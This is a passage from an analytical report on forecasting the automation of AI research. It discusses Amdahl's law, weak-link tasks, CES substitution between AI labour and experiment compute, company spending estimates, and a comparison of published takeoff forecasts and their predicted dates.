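Todd also suggests that Anthropic may have increased training compute unusually fast, since Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor. By the slopes above, five times the training compute would add 9 or 10 ECI points, more than enough to account for six months of progress. If this is the explanation, Mythos fits the idea that autonomy follows compute.

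### When autonomy runs ahead or falls behind

The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap between autonomy and effective compute stays constant. If agents always need 10 more ECI points than a model assumes before they can work alone, and scores rise 15 points a year, automation comes eight months later than the model predicts. If each increase in effective compute instead adds half as much to horizons as expected, the delay keeps growing, and the 50% horizon reaches a working year in mid-2030 instead of October 2028.

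Feedback makes both errors larger. A model that overestimates autonomy also overestimates how much AI helps researchers, so its simulated software improves too fast and the next stage of automation arrives too early. If autonomy is instead higher than effective compute suggests, the same model has AI start to speed up research too late.

Forecasters who set the threshold from time horizons or coding uplift correct for whatever gap exists today. Davidson's model and GATE take their thresholds from biology, so they have no such correction. Neither approach allows for a gap that opens later. Such a gap could open if companies get better at training AI on work with checkable answers while judgement on open-ended research improves more slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says rapid progress in such narrow skills is more likely in the near term than rapid progress in all skills.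 ECI could then keep rising by 15 or more points a year while people still had to choose the research directions.

A company that makes its agents autonomous by letting them think longer can run fewer of them on the same chips. If agents need ten times as much compute to finish a project alone, the company can run a tenth as many. They might not count as an Automated Coder under the original definition, which allowed 5% of the company's compute for running them. In that case, agents would become autonomous early, but research would speed up only when they needed less compute or the company got more chips.

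## Whether the tasks AI cannot yet do cap the speedup

If AI improves faster at coding than at judgement, people will keep doing some steps of AI research long after AI has taken over the rest. A step is a weakest-link task if AI can't yet do it well and doing more of the other steps can't make up for it. Such a task limits the whole process, so a company could automate nearly all of its research and still progress only moderately faster. How much these tasks limit progress depends on how much work is left for people and how soon AI learns to do it.

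### Amdahl's law

The standard calculation comes from computing. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors can't speed up the part of a program that has to run one step at a time. The same reasoning applies to research labour.

Suppose people need 100 hours for a project, and AI learns to do a share f of the work instantly. People still need 100 · (1 − f) hours for the rest, so the project goes faster by a factor of

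speedup = 1 / (1 − f)

If AI does its share f of the work only s times as fast as people, rather than instantly, the overall speedup falls to 1 / (1 − f + f/s).

| Share automated (f) | Hours left for people | Speedup if AI is instant | Speedup if AI is 10 times as fast as people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 9.9 |

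If automated work takes no time, automating half of a 100-hour project saves 50 hours and doubles its speed. Going from 90% to 99% automation saves only nine more hours but raises the speedup from 10-fold to 100-fold. Each halving of the remaining work doubles the speedup, so the last few percent add more to it than all the automation before them. Mistaking 98% automation for 99% would therefore double a forecaster's estimate of the speedup, from 50-fold to 100-fold.

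Automation beyond 90% can bring more than it seems to in the last column, because a researcher doesn't have to wait for the AI. If each project needs only one hour of her time, she can run 100 projects side by side, though each still takes about 11 hours. Kwa counts labour this way in his model for METR, so automating 99% of tasks gives a company 100 times as much research labour. Under the AI Futures Project's square-root rule, that would make research about ten times as fast. In Kwa's model, research output rises by a factor of only 2.6 with his middle value for α, partly because the extra labour has to share the same chips.

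### Weak links in the economy

Economists call a similar limit Baumol's cost disease. In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slowly improving services take up more of it. A country ends up spending most of its income on essential things that are hard to improve, and these then determine how fast it grows.

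Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this idea to research. They combine research tasks in a CES function with ρ below zero, and let the supply of machines keep growing. Once machines are abundant, research output is proportional to the number of human researchers multiplied by

(1 / (1 − f))^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson uses the same expression as the upper limit on the gain from partial automation. With a ρ of −2, the exponent is 1.5, so raising f from 50% to 90% makes research about 11 times as productive. But that gain happens only once, so if f then stays at 90% and ideas keep getting harder to find, growth eventually falls back to its old rate.

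If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, people's share might fall from 50% to 40%, then 32%. People never run out of tasks, but a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer of them, so research effort grows exponentially. For growth to explode, AI has to take over every task, unless tasks can replace one another more easily. If ρ is zero, automating a large enough share of tasks can be enough.

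Computers are an example of a weak-link technology. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times as productive. One reason is that they still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the argument. They set the elasticity σ between tasks at 0.3, which is a ρ of about −2.3 and close to the AI Futures Model's value for coding tasks. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

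(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Infinite productivity at cognitive tasks that make up a third of the economy would raise output by about 18%. If machines did 95% of all work and people had to do the last 5% forever, output would rise 3.6-fold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

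One piece of evidence for a low σ is that the share of income going to computers fell from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation and research speed each other up. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year.

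These dates are a poor guide to AI companies. Jones and Tonetti model research and ordinary production as being automated together, but an AI company could automate its own research decades before anyone automates nursing or construction. They also base the difficulty of finding ideas on the whole economy, which gives an r of one-third, well below most estimates for software.

The calibration is also sensitive to ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines had taken over by each date. The estimated rate of automation implies that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across American business, but halving that rate reduces the minimum gap to 0.1 points.

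By the same estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet productivity growth averaged only 1.2% a year. So automating most tasks doesn't necessarily speed up growth, at least when the automation takes 70 years.

### Weak links in research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same mathematics to research. In his main examples, machines start with half of the research tasks and a third of the budget, and ρ between tasks is −1. The table gives the initial speedup for a fixed budget. The 50% and 99% rows use his formula for cases he doesn't discuss.

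| Change in AI | Speedup of research |
| --- | --- |
| Infinitely good at the tasks machines already do | 2.25 |
| Takes over all human tasks, but is no better at them than today's machines are at theirs | 2.25 |
| Infinitely good, and takes over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Infinitely good, and takes over 50% of human tasks | 9 |
| Infinitely good, and takes over 90% of human tasks | 225 |
| Infinitely good, and takes over 99% of human tasks | 22,500 |

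As the second row shows, if AI isn't much better or cheaper than people, even complete automation only doubles the pace of research. A very large speedup requires AI that can do a broad range of research tasks and is extremely productive at them.

Jones expects the limits to vary by field. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, experiments would limit the speedup. AI research is in between, because the work is mostly thinking but researchers need chips to test their ideas.

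### What the weakest link might be

**Choosing directions** is the task most often proposed as the cap on the speedup. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that research depends on taste, coming up with ideas and other intangibles that nobody really knows how to train for. In April 2026, Anthropic described its own speedup as concentrated in engineering, not research judgement. A software developer who responded to Kwa's analysis of merged code said his main bottleneck was now finding good product ideas. He could easily test more ideas, but he found good ones about as often as before.

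Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) find in *AI in Science* that AI's benefits also differ between stages of research in other sciences. AI helps strongly with design, as with the protein-structure model AlphaFold, and more subtly with generating questions.

*TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste, treats **judging ambiguous results** as part of that skill. It argues that good taste saves compute, which explains why poor judgement would waste it, but this isn't evidence that AI will stay bad at judging results.

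Some work may also be missing from every list of tasks. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* calls this "dark matter", meaning the parts of a large project that don't fit neatly into any category. A forecaster who estimates f from a list of tasks would miss it. If it takes up 5% of researchers' time, AI that can do everything on the list gives at most a 20-fold speedup.

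**Verifying AI's work** creates a similar limit, because people may still have to spend time on tasks that AI has nominally taken over. Suppose that checking a result takes 5% as long as producing it by hand. If AI automates 99% of a 100-hour project, people spend one hour on the remaining work and about five on checking, so the speedup is about 17 instead of 100. Even complete automation can't make the project more than 20 times as fast until people trust the AI enough to check less. Halstead similarly suggests that trustworthiness could hold back the Automated Coder, but this is a forecaster's judgement, not a measurement.

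**Coordination** is already in the AI Futures Model through the square-root rule, which applies a penalty to large teams because their members duplicate work and wait for one another. The rule describes human teams, though, and Kwa suggests that AI researchers might coordinate better. One of the model's developers agreed that AI and people should ideally have different penalties.

**Long training runs** would limit the speedup even if AI could do every research task, because developers would still have to wait for them to finish. If a new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and three of those months are spent on training, doing everything else instantly would make generations arrive only four times as fast.

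Most of this evidence is opinion. It gives some reason to think that judgement will be harder to automate than coding, but to work out a cap on the speedup, a forecaster also needs to know how much of researchers' time each task takes. Kwa suggests ways to find out how fast that time is shrinking that would take fairly little effort. Companies could list what they automate each year, or give older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones.

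### The last one percent in three models

The models make different assumptions about the tasks that AI automates last. Kwa's model allows no substitution between tasks and no full automation. In the AI Futures Model, the substitution parameter ρ is about −2 between coding tasks, and the automation curve levels off at 105%. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, ρ is −0.5 between tasks, and the last task is automated at 10^36 FLOP.

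The table compares the models at 99% automation. The figures for the first two use Kwa's middle value for how quickly automation rises with effective compute. This makes their shapes comparable, but it isn't the AI Futures Model's own setting. The figures for Davidson's model assume that tasks are spread evenly on a log scale between his requirements for 20% and 100% automation.

| Model | Gain in labour at 99% | Growth in effective compute from 90% to 99% | Growth from 99% to 100% |
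| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kwa | 100-fold | 930-fold | Never gets there |
| AI Futures Model (coding only) | 100- to 1,000-fold | 18-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Full Takeoff Model | 100- to 1,000,000-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.1-fold |

The ranges run between Davidson's two limits for partial automation. The upper limit requires unlimited AI labour, which no company will have. It is so large because, when tasks can substitute for one another even slightly, a huge surplus of automated work partly makes up for a shortage of human work.

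These differences in labour lead to smaller differences in research when labour is only one input. With equal weights on labour and compute, and a fixed number of chips, a 1,000-fold increase in coding labour makes experiments go about 4.5 times as fast in the AI Futures Model. Kwa's 100-fold increase raises research output by a factor of 2.6, so a tenfold difference in labour becomes less than a twofold difference in research.

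The time it takes to go from 99% to 100% is sensitive to small changes in the level at which the curve flattens. At the early 2026 growth rate of 13-fold a year, it is under three months if the curve levels off at 105% and about nine months if it levels off at 101%. With Kwa's ceiling of exactly 100%, the curve never reaches 100%.

Kwa calls the 105% ceiling somewhat arbitrary. The developers set it above 100% because a ceiling of exactly 100% would leave people permanently better than AI at some important coding tasks, which they consider unrealistic. That seems right, but it would equally justify 101% or 120%. In the original version of their model, the time-horizon trend set the date of full coding automation, so the ceiling mainly affected how much help AI gave before then.

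Kwa assumes people will always have some research tasks left, but this doesn't stop progress either. He assumes it because, once AI does more than half of the research, each further gain in capability should automate a constant fraction of what is left. Aghion and his coauthors get steady growth from a fixed number of researchers in a very similar case. In Kwa's model, at 13-fold annual growth in effective compute, people's share of the work falls tenfold about every 2.6 years, so effective labour grows tenfold over the same period.

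### Ways around the remaining tasks

One reply to the weak-link argument is that people will move to whatever AI can't do. Jones and Tonetti's formula for infinitely productive machines leaves this out. With σ at 0.3, automating 99% of the work raises output about sevenfold if the people who did it stop working, and about 720-fold if they all move to the remaining 1%.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the example of a researcher who spends 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on other work. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, her old week's work takes 22 hours, an uplift of 1.8, as Amdahl's law predicts. Suppose she then spends 10 hours a week on coding and 30 on other work. Without AI, that week's work would take 130 hours instead of 40, an uplift of 3.25.

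Under Cunningham and Whitfill's assumptions, the true gain in value lies between the two figures. So for someone free to rearrange her time, Amdahl's law gives the minimum gain rather than a cap. The upper figure can be far too high because some of the new work consists of what they call "Cadillac tasks", which people would not do if AI had not made them quick.

However, L/(1−f) assumes that everyone whose tasks are automated can do the remaining work. Coders whose jobs AI has taken over may not be good at choosing research directions. If only one in ten of a company's staff can do the last 1% of tasks, those tasks get 10 times as much labour instead of 100 times. This seriously weakens L/(1−f) as a forecast, since the remaining work is likely to need the scarcest skills.

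A company could also reorganise its research around what AI does well. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* recommends combining the strengths of people and AI to shorten researchers' feedback loops, instead of waiting for AI that can do the whole job. Jones and Tonetti's framework allows for something similar, because a task can stay the same while the way of doing it changes. For example, farmers still till the soil, but they have gone from hand tools to ox-drawn ploughs to GPS-guided tractors.

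An AI company might run 100 experiments instead of one carefully chosen one and let AI sort through the results. This uses more compute, so it helps only if the experiments are small. The AI Futures Project expects companies with abundant AI labour to do the opposite and shift towards research that needs more labour and fewer experiments. Either change would make today's share of human work a poor guide to the eventual limit on the speedup.

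The remaining reply is that AI will learn to do the last tasks too. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Charles Jones's reasoning but argues that automation will happen sooner than he considers. It therefore expects economic growth of at least 30% by 2040, about three times the figure in Jones and Tonetti's fast calibration.

AI researchers disagree about how soon AI research will be fully automated. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They report that many in the field expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technology because they think it will automate AI research itself. But Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* notes that predictions of when every AI research task will be automated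 have ranged from years to centuries away.

Recent evidence favours the shorter end of that range. P-Zero Research's early results suggest that, at least where answers can be checked, AI is already improving at research taste, the skill most likely to limit the speedup. Past automation also needed a separate invention for almost every task, while a general model can get better at many tasks at once. Open-ended judgement could still take much longer to automate, since it is harder to train for.

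Kwa's model predicts a large speedup even if AI never automates the last percent of research work, so that last percent may have little effect on when research becomes much faster. It matters more for whether research keeps speeding up afterward. If people keep a fixed share of the work, even a small one, the gain from automation levels off, and further speedup requires the company to add people or chips, or the remaining people to get better at their jobs.

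## Whether scarce experiment compute caps the gain from more AI labour

Even if AI could do every research task, a company would still need chips to test its ideas. If the number of chips stays fixed while the AI workforce grows, the gain from each extra AI researcher depends on ρ, the substitution parameter between labour and compute. Automated researchers could speed up progress many times over before the shortage of chips prevented further gains if ρ is slightly below zero, but they would add almost nothing if it is far below zero.

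### Deriving the cap

The CES formula for research output is

X = (a · C^ρ + (1−a) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Set C and L to 1 for a company today, so that X is also 1, then hold C fixed and let L grow. When ρ is below zero, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the labour term disappears, which leaves

maximum X = a^(1/ρ)

With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, adding AI researchers could multiply research productivity by at most 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7.

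| ρ between labour and compute | Output with 1,000 times the labour, equal weights | Cap, equal weights | Cap if compute's weight is two-thirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 32 | None | None |
| −0.15 | 13 | 102 | 15 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| −2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The last column uses the weight that Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's research budget. At the AI Futures Model's median ρ of −0.15, raising the weight from one-half to two-thirds lowers the cap from 102 to 15, so the cap can't be estimated well from ρ alone.

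When ρ is close to zero, a company also needs far more labour to get near the cap. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.15, reaching half the cap takes about 2.5 million times the company's present labour, compared with only 17 times at −0.4. The cap of 102 at −0.15 therefore matters little to a company with 1,000 times its present labour, while the cap of 5.7 at −0.4 would limit its gains almost immediately.

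In the AI Futures Model, the cap applies only to how fast a company can run experiments. Research taste multiplies that speed, so better taste can still accelerate progress once the cap is reached. Other writers count smarter researchers as part of the labour input, L, so the same cap limits progress much more.

### Estimates from companies' spending

The only direct estimates for AI research come from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which examines how four companies divided their spending between staff and compute as prices changed. The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, with fewer than 30 yearly observations in all.

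They assume that each company gets its research done as cheaply as possible. The amount of research compute per worker, K/H, should then depend on the wage w and the price of compute r:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour and companies respond by using about 10% more compute per worker, σ is about 1. If they use much more than that, they are replacing labour with compute and σ is above 1.

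This version gives a σ of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6. At that value, scarce compute does not cap the gain from more labour. With equal weights on labour and compute, 100 times the labour would make research about 35 times as productive.

The second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. If chips become ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, an experiment that uses 1% of the largest run's compute costs 100 times as much as before. Companies have kept paying for these increasingly expensive experiments instead of replacing them with labour, which suggests that they need both. Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of −0.10 in this version. σ cannot be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

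The results only partly hold when the data or the method changes. The standard errors in brackets account for uncertainty in the data.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

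Whitfill and Wu describe all of these checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. That seems wrong for the 0.89 estimate, which is below 1 and so makes labour and compute complements even in the raw-compute version. It corresponds to a ρ of −0.12, close to the AI Futures Model's median. Its rough 95% interval runs from a cap of about 4 to no cap, so changing only the price data can remove the evidence for easy substitution.

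Their figures for research compute are also weak. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI's estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs that year suggests that research compute was closer to nine times training compute. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias σ if the true ratio were constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over time.

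This matters most for the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the data contain no variation in the number of experiments, whose scarcity they are supposed to test. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong. But they also point out that adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed σ so much if the raw-compute version were right.

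Kwa objected that wages and compute prices may not reflect what companies gain from each input. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output by 50% and that doubling its chips would raise it by 18%, yet the company spent more on chips. Under Cobb-Douglas and perfect competition, a company should spend on each input in proportion to how much that input contributes to output, and his figures departed from that proportion by a factor of about nine. He suspected that the theory's assumptions did not hold. Some compute came through partnerships such as Amazon's investment in Anthropic, perhaps not at market prices. The main constraint on hiring might be management time instead of wages, and companies might be buying chips to earn revenue or to prepare for automated research.

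One of the paper's authors agreed that bulk discounts on chips and the cost of growing quickly could bias σ, and suggested controlling for each company's earlier staff numbers. The author also cited OpenAI's 2024 spending as $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. With that ratio, Kwa's mismatch falls from ninefold to less than fourfold. His guess about the value of researchers is also doubtful, since his own 2026 model gives labour at most 35% of the returns. But the objection to the method is still valid, and it also applies to Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds, which depends on the same assumption.

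### Davidson's answer to the manufacturing estimates

Before these estimates existed, writers at Epoch AI argued for a low cap by comparing AI research with manufacturing. They cited a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which estimated a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in American factories, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. The Epoch writers thought this was low enough to end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold, but they admitted that they knew of no good estimate for AI research.

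Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He said economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies caps on the gain from about 2 to 100 times, and gave several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research. In most of the estimates, the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effects soon after the ratio changes. Charles Jones has suggested that businesses substitute more easily in the long run because they invent new ways of working, and Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

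Factory data also provide little evidence about the effect of smarter workers. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers compared a company whose researchers are all as good as its median employee with one whose researchers are all as good as its top employee. Their median guess was that the second would progress six times as fast. The gain over a real company's mixed staff would be smaller, but it could still account for much of the gain allowed by a cap of 5.7, even without more researchers or faster thinking. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but unlike the factory estimates, they are about AI research.

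Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. This is largely because he thinks a cap below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, given all the ways to save compute, such as running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping failed runs early. Someone who already expects a low cap has little reason to accept this judgement, and Davidson says a sceptic could reasonably reject it.

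He also argues that the difference between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. This understates the difference, because with 1,000 times the labour, research is 10 times as productive at −0.2 and 32 times as productive at 0. His overall estimate, which allows for much lower values of ρ, is a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

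### Which experiments are scarce

The history of the field counts against a low ρ if the scarce input is raw compute. Research compute grew by more than seven orders of magnitude between 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet started the deep learning boom, and 2025, while labour grew far less. If effective labour grew 100-fold and labour and compute matter equally today, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have raised output by less than 1% with a ρ of −0.4, and by about 10% with a ρ of −0.15. The first figure is hard to believe, because a few people's ideas changed the field in that period.

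A low ρ also predicts that companies will spend a smaller share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, but that share hasn't fallen. Davidson found the historical argument compelling and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2 if the input is raw compute.

The argument is much weaker if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. Their number has probably stayed flat or fallen, because companies have expanded their largest training runs at least as fast as their compute for experiments. Forethought replies that, if so, software progress should have slowed over the past ten years. But the evidence that it didn't is doubtful, since Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the measured gain to methods whose advantage grows with scale.

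The choice of input also determines whether better software can remove the cap. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs double, so research output doubles whatever ρ is. After a commenter on *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* worked through this case, one of its authors accepted that an explosion could happen even if labour and compute are complements, as long as both kinds of efficiency improve fast enough. Better software doesn't remove the cap if the input is near-frontier experiments, because it also makes the company's main model more capable, which raises the standard its experiments must meet.

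Much therefore depends on how well results from small models carry over to large ones. Josephson calls this a crux in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. In the forum discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one participant doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which were too weak to learn to reason. Another noted that many ideas that help small models fail or do harm at larger scale, and guessed that companies usually test new algorithms at a scale within a factor of 100 of the final training run.

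Greenblatt answered that a company could design its AI for a training run of 10^25 FLOP instead of a run 1,000 times as large, and so run far more experiments near that scale. He estimated that the company would lose a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which would be worthwhile if research at the smaller scale went 100 times as fast. He also noted that people still use old discoveries such as the Transformer, so results can't be useless outside the scale where researchers found them.

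His reply makes a cap near 1 unlikely, because a company with abundant labour and few chips would still have useful work to do. But it doesn't show that the cap is high. If the most valuable discoveries appear only in large models, a company working at a smaller scale may make rapid progress on less important ones.

### Companies with slower and faster researchers

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, considers whether compute caps the gain from more AI labour by imagining three companies, each with total compute equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

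| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to do the research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to current staff | Equal to the world's best 100 |

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. AutomatedCorp, which represents a company with fast automated researchers, has at least as large an advantage over NormalCorp as NormalCorp has over SlowCorp. He therefore expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20. If the cap were only 2 or 3, there would have to be some reason why losing labour slows progress so much more than adding labour speeds it up.

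CES with a negative ρ provides such an explanation. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, a company with a hundredth of the labour does research 26 times more slowly, while one with 100 times the labour does it only 4 times faster. With a ρ of −0.15, the first company is 15 times slower and the second is 7 times faster. SlowCorp's failure is therefore compatible with a low cap, provided today's companies happen to be near the point where labour and compute matter equally.

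Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that scarce experiment compute would leave little to gain from more AI labour. They imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have the same chips. The aliens could also argue from their own balance of labour and compute that faster researchers would hardly help, but they would be wrong.

A commenter on Davidson's note had earlier imagined a similar company, with OpenAI's resources but staff who think ten times more slowly and are no better than its median employee. Davidson replied on the sceptics' behalf that such a company would have more chips than it could write experiments for, so its staff wouldn't ask for more, whereas real researchers do, which is evidence that compute already limits them. But he doubted this defence, because the slow company could still use extra chips to search automatically through many designs or to run every experiment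 at full scale. He thought the slow-company example was probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version of the cap.

Another objection, from a participant in the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, is that today's research methods weren't designed for SlowCorp's ratio of 625,000 chips to each researcher. A company that had always had so few people would have automated its experiments much earlier and would do better than SlowCorp, though the participant found it too hard to imagine how much better. This weakens the inference from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp, which would at first have the opposite mismatch, with a huge staff using methods that assume plentiful chips. AutomatedCorp could probably adapt, so the cap might be low in the first weeks after automation and higher later.

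The thought experiments make caps of 2 or 3 look doubtful, but they can't distinguish a cap of 15 from one of 100, because they depend on guesses about how much an imaginary company would achieve.

### How to measure it

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. To save money, a company could vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

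Survey questions about doubling labour would help to estimate the weight on compute, but they would be of little use for estimating ρ. With equal weights, doubling labour raises output by 41% when ρ is 0, by 40% when it is −0.15 and by 38% when it is −0.4. These differences are too small for any survey to detect. With 100 times the labour, output rises by factors of 10, 6.8 and 3.9 for the same values of ρ, and it might be possible to detect those differences in an experiment.

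The company could measure ρ more cheaply by cutting a team's compute than by adding that much labour. A team with its usual staff and 1% of its usual chips should progress 10 times more slowly if ρ is 0, 15 times if it is −0.15 and 26 times if it is −0.4. The company would have to let the team adapt to having fewer chips before measuring its progress, or it would measure only the short-run ρ.

Such a trial would not show whether discoveries made with few chips work in the largest models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill suggest taking algorithms from small training runs and testing them at larger scales. They warn that a test at frontier scale needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

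No company appears to have published a randomised trial of this kind by late 2026. Whitfill and Wu said in August 2025 that they planned to run some. In September 2026 the paper on recursive self-improvement, which they co-wrote, still listed the experiment as something companies could do and called the 2025 estimates inconclusive. A month later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* left experiment compute out of its model. A software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of its simulations, but this assumes that a shortage of experiments never slows progress.

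## How the choice of constraint moves the predicted dates and speedups

The published models put automated AI research, or a milestone close to it, anywhere from 2027 to 2050. The table lists their central forecasts in order of publication.

| Model | Published | Input that decides the date | Milestone | Predicted date | What moves the date most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 2020 | Compute | AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution | 2050 | Compute needed for training |
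| Full Takeoff Model | 2023 | Compute | AI can do all hardware and software research | Late 2042 | Compute needed for the last task |
| *GATE* | March 2025 | Compute, and the money to buy it | AGI | 2034 | Probably the compute needed for the last task |
| *AI 2027* time horizon model | April 2025 | Autonomy | Superhuman coder | January 2027 or September 2028 | Whether time horizons grow superexponentially |
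| AI Futures Model | December 2025 | Autonomy | Superhuman coder | December 2031 | Whether time horizons grow superexponentially |
| Kwa's model for METR | February 2026 | Effective compute | AI does 99% of AI research and development | Mid-2032 | β, and how fast automation rises with effective compute |
| August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Autonomy, judged mainly by coding uplift | Automated Coder | November 2027, January 2029 or January 2030, depending on the forecaster | Today's uplift and its doubling time |
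| November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Varies with the method | Superhuman AI Researcher | February 2027 to mid-2028 | How much AI has sped up recent progress |

Forethought's growth model starts on the day AI can do all the research, so it gives a speedup but no date and has no row in the table.

The predicted dates are for different milestones, and that alone can move a date by years. In *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results from Davidson's simulations, the median date for AI that can do 20% of research tasks is late 2036, six years before the date in the table. A superhuman coder must also be much faster and cheaper to run than an Automated Coder, so a model that predicts both will put the superhuman coder later.

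The dates also come from different methods. Davidson's date is the median of many simulations, while December 2031 comes from a single run of the AI Futures Model with every parameter at its median. The August dates include the forecasters' own adjustments and assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

GATE's predicted date of 2034 needs the most caution. With its default settings, the model immediately assigns 20% of the world's output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. Actual investment has been far lower, so 2034 would be too early if the model's other assumptions were right. Epoch AI advises against reading GATE's results as precise predictions.

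### Growth rates matter more than the choice of input

Except for the *AI 2027* model, a forecast's publication date is a better guide to its predicted date than its decisive input is. The two oldest forecasts rely on compute and give the latest dates. But when the AI Futures Project put recent data into Davidson's model, the median moved to the late 2020s or early 2030s, close to the autonomy-based forecasts.

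Most of that change probably came from software. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing power. They underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, assuming 30% a year when the actual rate was 200%.

By a rough calculation, this error shifts the predicted date of full automation by ten years. Software growth of 30% a year adds 0.11 orders of magnitude to effective compute annually, and growth of 200% adds 0.48. At Davidson's average rate of about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, effective compute reaches his requirement for full automation in 2046. Raising only the software part from 0.11 to 0.48 increases the rate to 0.87 and brings the date forward to 2036.

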